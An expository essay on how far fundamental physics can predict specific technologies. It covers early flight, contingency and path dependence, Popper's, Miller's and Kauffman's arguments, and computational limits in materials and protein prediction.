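# Predicting Specific Technologies from Fundamental Physics

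## What there is to predict about a technology

Predicting specific technologies from fundamental physics means working out from the basic equations of physics which machines, materials and methods a civilisation will develop. These equations describe how any system evolves from a given state, but not which systems exist. The subject belongs partly to physics and partly to economics and the history and philosophy of science, because particular people also have to invent, pay for and use a technology.

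### What a law supplies and what a forecast needs

A law of physics relates a system's present state to its later states. If x₀ is the complete state of the system now, the law supplies a function F that gives its state at a later time t, so that x(t) = F(x₀, t). Newton's law of gravitation, together with the positions, velocities and masses of the planets tonight, yields their positions a century from now. The law does not specify how many planets there are, which has to be found by observation. Quantum mechanics has the same structure, except that its predictions for measurements are probabilities.

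A forecaster who has F therefore still needs x₀, which for a technology includes the contents of workshops, bank accounts and people's heads. She also needs a way to compute F for a system that size. Since people are made of atoms too, the computation would in principle cover what they will try to build, but nobody can compute a society atom by atom, so she has to find that out another way.

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that missing physics is not the bigger difficulty, because physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Those laws make up the Core Theory, which joins the Standard Model of particle physics to Einstein's general relativity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means that it describes nature accurately within some range of energies and interaction strengths but may not hold outside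 that range. Carroll argues that the theory itself specifies this range, so once experimenters have tested it there, there is reason to trust it throughout the range, even for arrangements of matter that no one has yet examined. The tested range includes the conditions of everyday life.

Carroll limits the claim to one level of description. Much remains unknown at higher levels, such as those of materials or economies. He also observes that technology since 1947 has continued to use known particles and forces. A future device could depart from this pattern by operating at energies beyond the tested range, and the argument does not cover such a device. But for machines made of ordinary atoms under ordinary conditions, ignorance of the fundamental laws cannot be the main obstacle to prediction.

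### Six targets, and the aeroplane

The question of whether physics could have predicted a technology may be about the technology's limits, capability, design, order among other inventions, date or use. Each of these aspects is a possible prediction target. Heavier-than-air flight shows how much these targets differ. By 1845 Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes had published the equations of motion for a viscous fluid such as air. The equations only approximate what air's molecules do, but the approximation is very good. They had been publicly available for more than half a century when the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in December 1903.

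Limits are bounds that no version of a technology can pass. A wing holds an aircraft up by pushing air down, which takes power. For a single wing of span b, carrying weight W at speed v through air of density ρ, the least possible power is about 2W²/(πρvb²). The Wrights' machine weighed roughly 340 kilograms with its pilot, spanned 12.3 metres and moved through the air at about 13.5 metres a second. That gives a minimum of about 2.8 kilowatts, just under four horsepower. Two stacked wings, which the Wrights used, need slightly less. Their engine delivered about twelve horsepower, and propeller losses and the drag of struts, wires and pilot accounted for most of the difference. Physics completely determined this limit, but Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues in Göttingen worked out the theory behind the formula only in the 1910s, when aeroplanes were already flying, so a limit can follow from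 known equations for decades before anyone derives it.

A capability is something a technology lets its users do, by whatever means. Here it was carrying a person through the air, under control, in a machine heavier than the air it displaced. This was feasible because the laws of physics permitted it and the available matter and energy were enough to build it, whether or not anyone yet knew how. Eric Drexler's exploratory engineering uses established physics to show this kind of feasibility for systems no one can yet build. Physics did not determine whether anyone would make the effort to build a flying machine.

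Design is the particular arrangement of parts that delivers the capability, and the laws of physics allowed many arrangements for flight. The Wrights put the elevator in front of the wings, rolled the machine by twisting the wingtips, and drove two propellers with chains. Other builders soon moved the elevator to the tail and used hinged flaps instead of twisting the wings. A helicopter has no fixed wings at all. All of these designs obey the same equations. The equations ruled out an enormous number of arrangements as too heavy or too hard to control. A reader of Stokes with unlimited computing power might have listed the ones that remained, but could not have determined from the list which one somebody would build first.

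Physics partly determines the order in which technologies can appear. A powered aeroplane needs an engine that yields enough power for its weight, so the light engine had to come before the aeroplane. The Wrights' engine burned petrol, but steam could also work, and the Besler brothers flew a steam-powered biplane in California in 1933. Physics does not constrain the order of some other technologies. For example, it would have allowed hot-air balloons before the printing press, because a balloon needs a light, fairly airtight bag and a fire, and people had cloth and fire for many centuries before the Montgolfier brothers launched theirs in 1783.

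The date of the first powered flight, 17 December 1903, depended even less on physics. Physics ruled out dates before a suitable engine existed, but after that the date depended on money, skill and luck. The Wright brothers had tried three days earlier. Wilbur won a coin toss for the first attempt, climbed too steeply and damaged the machine, so Orville took the next turn after the repairs.

Orville's twelve-second flight of about 37 metres gave little indication that aeroplanes would be used for airmail, bombing or package holidays. Physics limited which uses were practical, since the energy needed to keep a load aloft makes an aeroplane a poor way to move coal, but within those limits people decided what flight was for. Bostrom (2009) makes the general point in *The Future of Humanity* that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. Norman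 argues in a short note, *You can't predict the future by inventing it*, that inventors have no special advantage in foreseeing this. He replies to the physicist Dennis Gabor's remark that futures can be invented even if they cannot be predicted, saying that inventions do change the future but that no one can foresee their long-term impact. He gives no systematic evidence for this maxim, which is probably too strong for the first few years of an invention's life.

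### Contingency and path dependence

Most of what physics left open in this story was contingent, meaning that it depended on events that could have gone otherwise under the same laws. One example is which brother flew first. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, separates different senses of contingency using a distinction from the philosopher John Beatty. An outcome is contingent *per se* if the earlier state of the world was not enough to bring it about. It is contingent *upon* an earlier event if changing that event would have led to a different outcome, even if every step was predictable. Martin then divides the *per se* kind in two. Indeterminist contingency requires real randomness in the world. Incompleteness contingency requires only that some specified set of causes be insufficient to produce the outcome, and other causes may complete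 the explanation without any randomness.

The relevant sense here is incompleteness contingency, with the fundamental laws as the specified causes. The Wrights' forward elevator is contingent in this sense even if the universe is deterministic, because the laws do not determine it without an earlier state of the world.

Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, treats contingency as almost wholly independent of determinism. On his account, it depends on whether the histories that were possible at some moment converge or diverge. The 1914 attempt on Archduke Franz Ferdinand's life could have succeeded or failed. If war would have followed in both cases, it was inevitable in a useful sense, whether or not chance decided the shooting. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, similarly makes contingency a matter of degree, rising with an outcome's sensitivity to initial conditions, and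 warns against confusing it with chance. Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape*, thinks that sensitivity doesn't account for how the small initial differences arise, and he would let chance produce them from an identical start. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a forecaster who has only the laws, since they give her neither the initial conditions nor the outcomes of chance events.

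Path dependence is a narrower property. A process has it when the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on the starting conditions and the rules. For example, if the first railway company in a country chooses the track width its engineer prefers and every later company copies it, two companies with fixed and opposite preferences will give the country wide or narrow track depending on which opens first. No step involves chance, so a deterministic process can be path dependent, provided that something outside the rules settles the order of events.

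Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, defines the term by order in this way and allows the rule to be either deterministic or random. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, treats it instead as a property of random processes, present when the long-run distribution of outcomes changes with the process's own history. The two definitions classify a standard model, the Pólya urn, differently. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of maroon eventually settles down, but it can settle at any value, and early draws strongly influence which. The urn is path dependent by David's definition but not by Page's, because Page's requires the order of draws to matter and here only the tally does. Three maroons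 and then a brown have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. A brown and then three maroons have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20, and both sequences leave the same urn. Page's definition is stricter, and it suits inventions better, since what people have already built often determines what they can build next.

A process can be random and still have a predictable outcome. In what Page calls the Balancing Process, each draw from the urn adds a ball of the opposite colour. Whenever maroon gets ahead, maroon draws become more likely and add brown balls, so maroon's share moves back towards one half. David describes random processes with a single possible end state as "pre-destined".

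Path dependence also differs from chaos, although David quotes two economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who treated the two as the same. A chaotic system is deterministic, but tiny differences in its starting state grow into large differences later. Beatty paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as saying that the present determines the future, but "the approximate present does not approximately determine the future". A perfect measurement of the starting state would remove this difficulty, but it would not help with the railways unless it also included whatever decides which company opens first.

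Finally, ignorance is a fact about the forecaster, and it is separate from whether physical law fixes the outcome. Physical law fixes the highest temperature at which any material can superconduct at ordinary pressure, but nobody knows what that temperature is. We do know who won the Wrights' coin toss, although the result was contingent.

Beatty recounts an experiment on bacteria that illustrates several of these ideas. Richard Lenski and his colleagues started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in identical conditions. The growth medium contained citrate, which the bacteria could not use as food. After 30,000 generations none of the populations could use it, but by 31,500 generations one could. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and run its evolution again. Citrate use appeared repeatedly. Earlier chance changes had evidently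 put this lineage within reach of the new ability, so the cause was not just a single very rare mutation that the other populations would also have sooner or later. The outcome was open when the experiment began but had become fairly likely by a later point in one lineage.

### Which predictions are in dispute

Bostrom argues that a technology's long-run arrival can be easier to predict than the next step towards it. He gives the example of a traveller. Nobody may be able to tell where she will be one hour into her journey, yet it may be quite predictable that she will have reached her destination after five. He grants that if human history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or invention might only trickle along without one. He still expects most of the important basic capabilities to arrive in the long run, and he states this idea more precisely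 as the technological completion conjecture. However, the traveller is predictable because she has a destination and intends to get there, and it is an open question whether technology has anything similar.

Most people would agree that physics limits what technologies can do but doesn't determine when they are invented or how they are used. People disagree about whether every feasible and important capability eventually gets built, and whether a forecaster could know beforehand which designs will work and which must come first. They also disagree about dates when the forecaster is an advanced agent, meaning any reasoner far more capable than present humans, because such an agent might reach an invention in fewer experiments or fewer years than people would need.

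## Why laws and present knowledge do not contain future inventions

Some philosophers and scientists think a general argument can settle part of this dispute. Future inventions may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, on guesses that can't be derived from any law, or on uses that nobody could list in advance. If any of these claims is right, a forecaster who knows the laws of physics and everything discovered so far still can't work out what people will invent, however well she calculates.

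### Popper and MacIntyre on future knowledge

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, directed his argument against historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws from which a social scientist could predict its future. Marx was one of his main targets. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he reduced the argument to five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, examines one by one. In paraphrase they are:

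1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The argument's application to technology depends almost entirely on step 2, because an invention is itself new knowledge. Popper supports this step by remarking that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will know only tomorrow. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would cause mass starvation but could not have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

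Popper's remark is true almost by definition. "Future knowledge" in his sense means what people will know later but don't know today, so nobody has any of it now. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares this to a professor who warns his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, since nobody can know the answer to a question he doesn't know the answer to. The warning is correct, but it doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, logic alone doesn't guarantee that people will learn anything new. The article considers it a good bet that they will, since past discoveries so often came as a surprise. That is a good reason, but it is evidence from history and not the logical argument that Popper claimed to have.

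Popper's remark also leaves open how much a forecaster can know about a discovery without having made it. She can have good reasons to believe that someone will have found a way to send moving pictures by 1950 without being able to suggest how. Mises Wire gives this example: at the beginning of the twentieth century some people predicted television although they did not understand how to make a set. A forecaster could also put a probability on the claim, say 70 per cent by 1950. Popper's remark does not rule this out either, because she can know the odds that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution.

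In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that no one can predict an invention that consists in working out a radically new concept, because predicting it requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it. He imagines two people talking in the Stone Age. One predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it.

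The wheel story works because the forecaster predicts a design. If he had said only that people would soon find a way to move heavy loads with much less effort, he would have predicted a capability without inventing anything. Even after predicting the design, he does not seem to have lost anything. He wanted to know what a wheel would be like, and now he knows years early, although he can no longer call this foreseeing someone else's idea. He can still try to predict who will first make a hub that turns without jamming, and whether anyone will want one.

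The "we" in Popper's remark also matters, because one group's future knowledge may be another's present knowledge. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption method that does not require the sender and receiver to share a secret key beforehand. GCHQ kept it secret, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method. Cocks's colleagues could have described the American invention in detail before the Americans made it. Popper's argument does not rule out prediction by someone who already knows what the inventors have yet to discover.

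Popper never claimed that all social prediction was impossible. He distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*. Science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent, and Popper thought modern society was none of these. In the notation x(t) = F(x₀, t), astronomers can measure the few numbers in x₀ that matter, and nothing outside the system disturbs the system before the eclipse.

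Popper also distinguished laws from trends, and counted technical progress as a trend. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so he held that it could not support a prediction of either kind. This is too strict for a forecaster who is content to be right more often than chance. Popper's own argument also relies on a trend, since step 1 applies to the future only if knowledge keeps growing and keeps changing history, which is itself a modest prediction about history. Such doubts have a long history, and Peter Urbach expressed his in the title of a 1978 article, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* A defender of Popper can accept that the argument relies on a trend without losing much, since someone can expect surprises in general and still be unable to foresee any particular one.

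The remaining argument is fairly strong but narrow. People cannot now know the content of discoveries they have not yet made. Forecasters therefore cannot predict new designs, or any uses or order of invention that depend on the details of those designs. The argument does not rule out predicting limits that follow from known laws, or capabilities that a forecaster can describe by what they do. It rules out predicting dates only if the forecaster insists on certainty.

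### Whether a predictor can predict itself

In 1950 Popper had tried to prove the stronger claim that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, count three arguments in his paper. Two of them are, roughly, that a predictor cannot describe its own act of describing and that it cannot contain enough information about itself. Rummens and Cuypers treat these as limits on memory and measurement, and set such limits aside to ask what would remain unpredictable without them.

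Popper's other argument uses Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it would later be able to say if the information it held at that later time was consistent. Gödel's result means the computer cannot decide the later question, and Popper inferred that it cannot decide the earlier question about its own behaviour either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a better predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message. This computer could easily predict its error message, so Popper has not found a physical event that it must fail to predict.

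They think a simpler argument does succeed. Suppose a forecaster has to announce which of two track widths a railway company will choose, and the company reads the announcement and always chooses the other width. Any announcement she makes will be wrong, however much computing power she has. The company needs no free will, because a very simple program could follow the same rule. Everything in the story can be deterministic, and an observer outside the universe, whose prediction never enters it, could still foresee both the failed announcement and the choice.

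This result depends on the company learning the forecast, so it doesn't apply to a forecaster who keeps the forecast secret. The philosopher Michael Scriven had a version that needs no announcement. In it, the company has the same information and predictive ability as the forecaster, works out the forecast for itself and then defies it. Neither version applies to a forecaster who keeps quiet and is much more capable than the people she is studying. Takács nevertheless treats the paradox as a stronger argument against "scientific determinism" than quantum mechanics provides, on the grounds that it shows the idea of an all-knowing predictor to be self-contradictory. That may be right, but forecasting technology requires much less than an all-knowing predictor.

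Inventors seldom set out to defy forecasts, and if someone publishes a workable design, other people are likely to build it sooner. The paradox proves that a forecaster who announces her predictions will get at least one kind of event wrong, but it gives no reason to think that inventions are usually of that kind. Where it applies at all, it concerns the choice between known designs, or a date that somebody has a motive to change. An agent forecasting its own research faces the simpler problem from MacIntyre's story, which is that predicting a result in full detail is the same as obtaining it.

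### Miller on causes and effects

David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick and a former assistant of Popper's, argues in *Putting Science to Work* (2023) that a complete theory would not provide engineers with their designs even if they had it today. His argument rests on the logical form of laws and needs no assumption about the growth of knowledge. Most laws have the form "whenever a situation of type A occurs, an effect of type C follows". Given a theory T that contains such a law, and given A, anyone can deduce C. An engineer starts with the effect she wants, such as a machine that stays in the air, and has to find an A that she can build and that will bring it about. Deductive logic has no rule for getting from T and C to A.

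Miller compares her to someone who knows a tune and wants to find its name. With a catalogue arranged by title, she can look up how any named piece goes, but she can't easily look up a piece by its sound.

Miller sees only two ways for an inventor to work from a theory T. She could list the logical consequences of T one after another until a useful law turns up. A machine could do this, but it would produce an overwhelming number of worthless results. For example, if T implies that nothing has the property A, then in formal logic T also implies that everything with property A flies. Or she could guess a property A and use T to calculate what something with that property would do. Miller concludes that a guess has to come first, and that it comes from imagination.

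Miller's best illustration is a metal model in the Kyoto University Museum, part of a set that came from Germany at the end of the nineteenth century. It turns steady rotation into a back-and-forth motion that is much quicker on the return than on the way out. Miller asked several engineers how they would design such a machine. All of them knew classical mechanics well, but only one could give an adequate answer.

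One common solution is a crank with a slotted lever. A pin on the crank moves in a circle of radius r at constant speed and slides in a slot along the lever, rocking it from side to side. The lever's pivot lies outside the circle, at a distance d from its centre. The lever reaches the ends of its swing when it is tangent to the circle, and the two points of contact divide the circle unequally. The shorter arc, on the pivot's side, covers an angle of 2 arccos(r/d). If d is twice r, that angle is 120 degrees, which leaves 240 degrees for the other stroke, so the return takes half as long as the outward journey. Anyone who knows school geometry can check this once somebody has suggested a pin and a slot. Miller's engineers knew the geometry, but nobody had given them that suggestion. A handful of conversations is only anecdotal evidence, but readers can repeat the experiment on themselves.

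Miller admits an exception. The period t of a simple pendulum depends on its length l and the strength of gravity g according to t = 2π√(l/g). Each period goes with exactly one length, so a clockmaker can calculate the length without guessing, using l = gt²/4π². For a period of two seconds, it is just over 99 centimetres. Miller calls such cases unusual, but they are probably more common than he allows, since engineers solve equations backwards every day. They do so after someone has thought of the kind of device, and the laws can then fix the numbers in its design. For example, a builder with a given engine could use the formula for the least power that can keep a wing aloft to find the span she needs, but only once she has decided to use a wing.

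Miller adds historical cases in which theory was not enough. Within a few years of identifying HIV in the 1980s, biologists had its whole genome and knew what each of its proteins did, yet a quarter of a century after the discovery there was no effective vaccine. Smallpox had virtually disappeared by 1976 because of a vaccine whose makers knew none of these details about the smallpox virus. Lord Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh, who both made important contributions to fluid mechanics, did not believe in heavier-than-air flying machines, and Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power. These men understood the relevant science as well as anyone alive, but did not see from it even that these technologies were feasible.

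Miller argues that science helps technology by ruling things out. If a theory implies that an action will have an unacceptable result, nobody needs to try it. Once doctors knew that a virus causes the common cold, they could drop antibiotics as a cure without testing each one. Popper had already pointed out that any natural law can be stated as a prohibition, so the conservation of energy becomes "you cannot build a perpetual motion machine".

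The physicist Deutsch (2011) gives theory a much larger role in *The Beginning of Infinity*. In a passage that Miller quotes and rejects, Deutsch says that technological progress since the Enlightenment has depended specifically on the creation of explanatory knowledge, or knowledge of how and why things work. People dreamed of flying to the moon for millennia, but they began to understand what the journey would need only with Newton's theories of forces and momentum. Deutsch holds that people who can create and use such explanations can transform nature in any way the laws of physics allow.

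Miller objects that the vacuum tube owed nothing to theory when it was invented. He sees no reason why other sophisticated devices could not have come from relentless trial and error, as bicycles and beer did, "though much more slowly". Miller concedes a great deal with that last phrase, because if explanations greatly reduce the number of guesses people have to try, technology may depend on them in practice even though logic does not require it. Deutsch's claim is about what has happened since the Enlightenment. A rocket engineer who knows about momentum still has to guess, but she considers only machines that throw something backwards. The two men disagree less about designs than their language suggests, since Deutsch also thinks that new explanations begin as conjectures.

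A more damaging reply is that a machine can do the guessing. Miller dismisses as hopeless the listing of a theory's logical consequences, but a program could list designs instead. It might generate thousands of linkages of rods, pins and slots, calculate the motion of each, and keep any whose return stroke is quick. No one would need an insight into quick returns, although somebody would have to choose the parts and write the test. Whether this is practical depends on how many candidates there are and how long each takes to calculate, which varies greatly between technologies.

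Miller's logical point still holds, because the program generates guesses first and then checks them against the law. But for prediction, it doesn't matter whether a forecaster deduced a design or found it by automated search, as long as she has it early. Miller's argument shows that nobody can deduce designs directly from the laws. It also applies to capabilities whose feasibility can be shown only by sketching a design that would deliver them. It does not apply to limits, since he thinks ruling things out is exactly what laws are useful for. He says nothing about the order or dates of inventions, except that each must wait until someone or something makes the right guess.

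### Kauffman on uses nobody can list

An automated search needs a test, which can be written only if someone already knows what the thing is for. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) challenges the assumption that someone does. The paper is about living things, but Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, has extended the argument to tools and economies.

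They note that to apply a law of motion, a physicist must first choose a phase space, the set of all states the system could be in, described by quantities such as position and momentum. The law then determines the system's path through this space. In evolution, they argue, the relevant quantities are functions, such as pumping blood or hearing, and new functions keep appearing. A part's function is whatever it does that helps keep the organism going. A heart also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping blood is its function. They then claim that the possible uses of a part are "indefinite and unorderable", so no algorithm can list them. If so, nobody can write down evolution's phase space beforehand, and without a phase space there are no equations of motion. They conclude that no law entails the course of evolution.

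Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a chosen depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them, leaving a sac of air and water that natural selection could adapt to a new purpose. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside them. The bladder would make such an organism possible without causing it to evolve, a relation the researchers call enablement. Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists.

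Kauffman's standard technological example is a screwdriver. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) suggests tying one to a stick to spear fish, then renting it out for 5 per cent of the catch. The commentary argues that many innovations are new uses for old objects, not new combinations of them. Kauffman also tells a story about the invention of the tractor, which he describes only as "said to be true". The engineers needed a massive engine, but every chassis they put it on broke. Eventually one noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. A list of engine functions drawn up beforehand would probably not have included holding up the vehicle.

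The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody can list the uses, and the support for that premise is thin. Longo and colleagues ask whether we could name every new function that might evolve from existing human features over the next three million years. They report that everyone says no, because we could neither name all the environments that might select for such a function nor know when the list was complete. This is a persuasive case that people cannot make the list, but it falls well short of proving that no algorithm could. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, go further and argue that set theory does not apply to affordances, the opportunities for use that things offer, so that no mathematical theory of them is possible.

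One physical objection is that possible objects and descriptions of their uses can all be listed in principle. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of limited size and energy can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. For a kilogram of matter within a sphere of one metre radius, his bound allows about 2 to the power 2.6 × 10⁴³ states. Nobody could examine that many, but the number is finite, so a complete list of the possible contents of a workshop could exist. Descriptions of uses can also be listed. A computer that printed every string of letters, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, would eventually print every use of a screwdriver that anyone could put into words.

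Kauffman's side can answer that configurations are not functions. The same screwdriver can turn screws in a workshop and spear fish on a riverbank, and a description of its atoms includes neither use. The objector can then widen the region to include the river, the fish and the hungry person using it. Two such regions that are physically identical will hardly differ in what the screwdriver is good for. But neither the list nor the computer's printout shows which entries contain something useful, and in the printout the fish spear appears among a vast quantity of nonsense.

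So the claim that uses cannot be listed seems too strong. It is more plausible that no feasible procedure picks out the genuine uses from everything else. This difficulty is similar to Miller's, except that the engineer looking for a quick return knew what she wanted. A forecaster of uses also has to discover what people will want, and that changes as new things come into existence.

The number of possibilities also makes prediction harder. Longo and colleagues point out that there are 20²⁰⁰ (about 10²⁶⁰) possible proteins of 200 amino acids, too many for the universe to make in 10³⁹ times its present age, even with every particle taking part at the fastest rate physics allows. Most complex things will therefore never exist, and which ones do depends on history. But they also note that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar camera-like eyes, and they take this to mean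 that evolution is not simply random. If seeing was likely to evolve more than once, some functions may be predictable, even though nobody could list them all.

This argument casts the most doubt on predictions of how technologies will be used. It also casts doubt on predictions of designs that give an old part a new job, and of capabilities that nobody has yet thought of wanting. If each new object enables others that were not possible before, the order of later inventions also becomes uncertain. Predictions of physical limits remain secure, because energy is conserved however people use an object.

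Machines can already produce part of such a list. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems repurpose objects, prompts a model for six different uses of a single part of an object, one for normal life and five for increasingly severe emergencies, along with the conditions under which each would fail. This is some evidence against the idea that finding new uses takes special human insight. But the prompt also tells the model to leave out uses too rare to be practical and to consider the part alone. Either instruction might well have excluded the engine block's new use, since no one had yet built a tractor that way and the block's new job was to carry all the other parts.

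## How far computation from known laws can find new materials

A program that searches through designs has to calculate what each candidate would do. For a new material, such as a stronger magnet or a better superconductor, that calculation starts from the Schrödinger equation, published in 1926. In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the exact equations were much too complicated to solve. He called for approximate methods, and physicists and chemists have since developed very good ones. Materials are therefore a fair test of how much a forecaster can predict using known laws and a computer.

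### Why the exact equations are out of reach

Two particles that each have two possible states, such as electrons whose spins point up or down, have four joint arrangements. Three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. In classical physics the system is in one of these arrangements, and n entries are enough to specify which. A quantum state can combine all the arrangements at once, with a separate number for each, so a full description needs 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes of memory. For 300 particles it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even a grain of table salt has far more than 300 particles, since it contains about 10¹⁸ atoms.

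Fortunately, nobody wants most of those numbers. Someone looking for a new compound mainly wants the energy of its ground state, the state of lowest energy, because a compound may fall apart if the same atoms would have less energy in some other arrangement. In the 1960s Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Sham developed density functional theory, or DFT, which gets at this energy through the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. The density is a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are. If ρ is the density, the ground-state energy is

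E₀ = the minimum over all ρ of (V[ρ] + F[ρ]).

V[ρ] is the electrons' energy in the electric field of this material's nuclei, and it is easy to calculate. F[ρ] covers the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion, and it is the same for every material. Nobody has a practical formula for the exact F, so researchers use approximations.

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, showed that an efficient formula for F that is accurate in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. They started from the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between neighbouring points on a square grid and putting two electrons on the same point takes extra energy. They added a magnetic field that can differ from point to point, and proved that a suitable choice of fields can encode any problem in a class called QMA.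 This class consists of yes-or-no problems where a quantum computer could quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, but probably couldn't quickly find one. An efficient formula for F would let an ordinary computer quickly find the model's ground-state energy and so solve every problem in QMA, which hardly any computer scientist thinks possible.

The proof requires an accuracy that becomes finer as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete point out that a fixed accuracy is usually enough in practice, and that DFT is highly successful at providing it. The proof also uses magnetic fields unlike any in an ordinary crystal, though *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) gives a similar result without them. Both results concern the worst case. According to *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013), such theorems show that a boundary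 exists but not how far away it is.

If even a quantum computer could not find a material's ground state in a reasonable time, the material, which also obeys quantum mechanics, would probably not settle into it either. The atoms in window glass, for example, never reach their lowest-energy arrangement, which is a crystal. To predict the glass's properties, a forecaster would need to know how it was cooled, and the ground state would be little help.

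### A question that no algorithm can answer in general

In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved a stronger result about a different quantity, the energy difference between a system's ground state and its next state. A system has a spectral gap if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the system becomes. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it has a spectral gap.

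Their proof describes a family of imaginary materials, one for each whole number n. In each material, identical particles sit on a square grid and interact with their neighbours in the same way everywhere. These interactions force the ground state to contain a record of a computer program running on the input n. The material has a spectral gap if the program eventually stops, and no gap if it runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. An algorithm that could detect every spectral gap would be able to tell this, so no such algorithm exists. A physicist who simulated larger and larger pieces of one of these materials might see no gap until one suddenly appeared at some enormous size. No general method can calculate that size in advance.

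The theorem is about infinite grids, but engineers use only finite pieces, whose gaps a computer could in principle calculate. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, and they did not know whether the result would survive small changes in the interactions. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result from grids to chains of particles, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behaviour is unstable in chains. Nobody has identified a real material that behaves this way, so forecasters have little reason to worry about the theorem for now.

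### Proteins, and learning from measurements

Protein folding shows how different a problem's worst cases can be from the ones people care about. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to calculate the shape from the sequence. In one simplified model, the chain lies on a grid, each amino acid either avoids water or doesn't, and the best fold puts as many water-avoiding pairs as possible side by side. In 1998 two groups of computer scientists proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

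Yet in a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind, predicted about two thirds of the protein structures roughly as accurately as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, but their reliability varies. In human proteins, only 58 per cent of the amino acids had confidently predicted positions, although many of the others belong to stretches with no fixed shape.

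Evolution tends to keep proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not worst cases. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent half a century measuring. It compares each sequence with those of related proteins, since two amino acids that tend to change together are often in contact. It does not solve the Schrödinger equation. Its success is good evidence that protein shapes are predictable, but much weaker evidence that someone with only the laws of physics could have predicted them.

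### Anderson's objection

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson raised a difficulty that faster computers might not remove. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways that require new concepts to describe, and he thought finding these concepts was as fundamental as particle physics.

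Anderson's main example was broken symmetry. In a molecule of ammonia, the nitrogen atom sits on one side of three hydrogen atoms, although the equations are the same for both sides. It flips from one side to the other tens of billions of times a second, so the molecule's ground state is still symmetrical. Heavier molecules flip more slowly, and a molecule of sugar effectively never does. Solving the equations exactly for the ground state of sugar would give an even combination of left-handed and right-handed forms. Sugar cane contains only one of them, and predicting that would require knowing something about the history of life.

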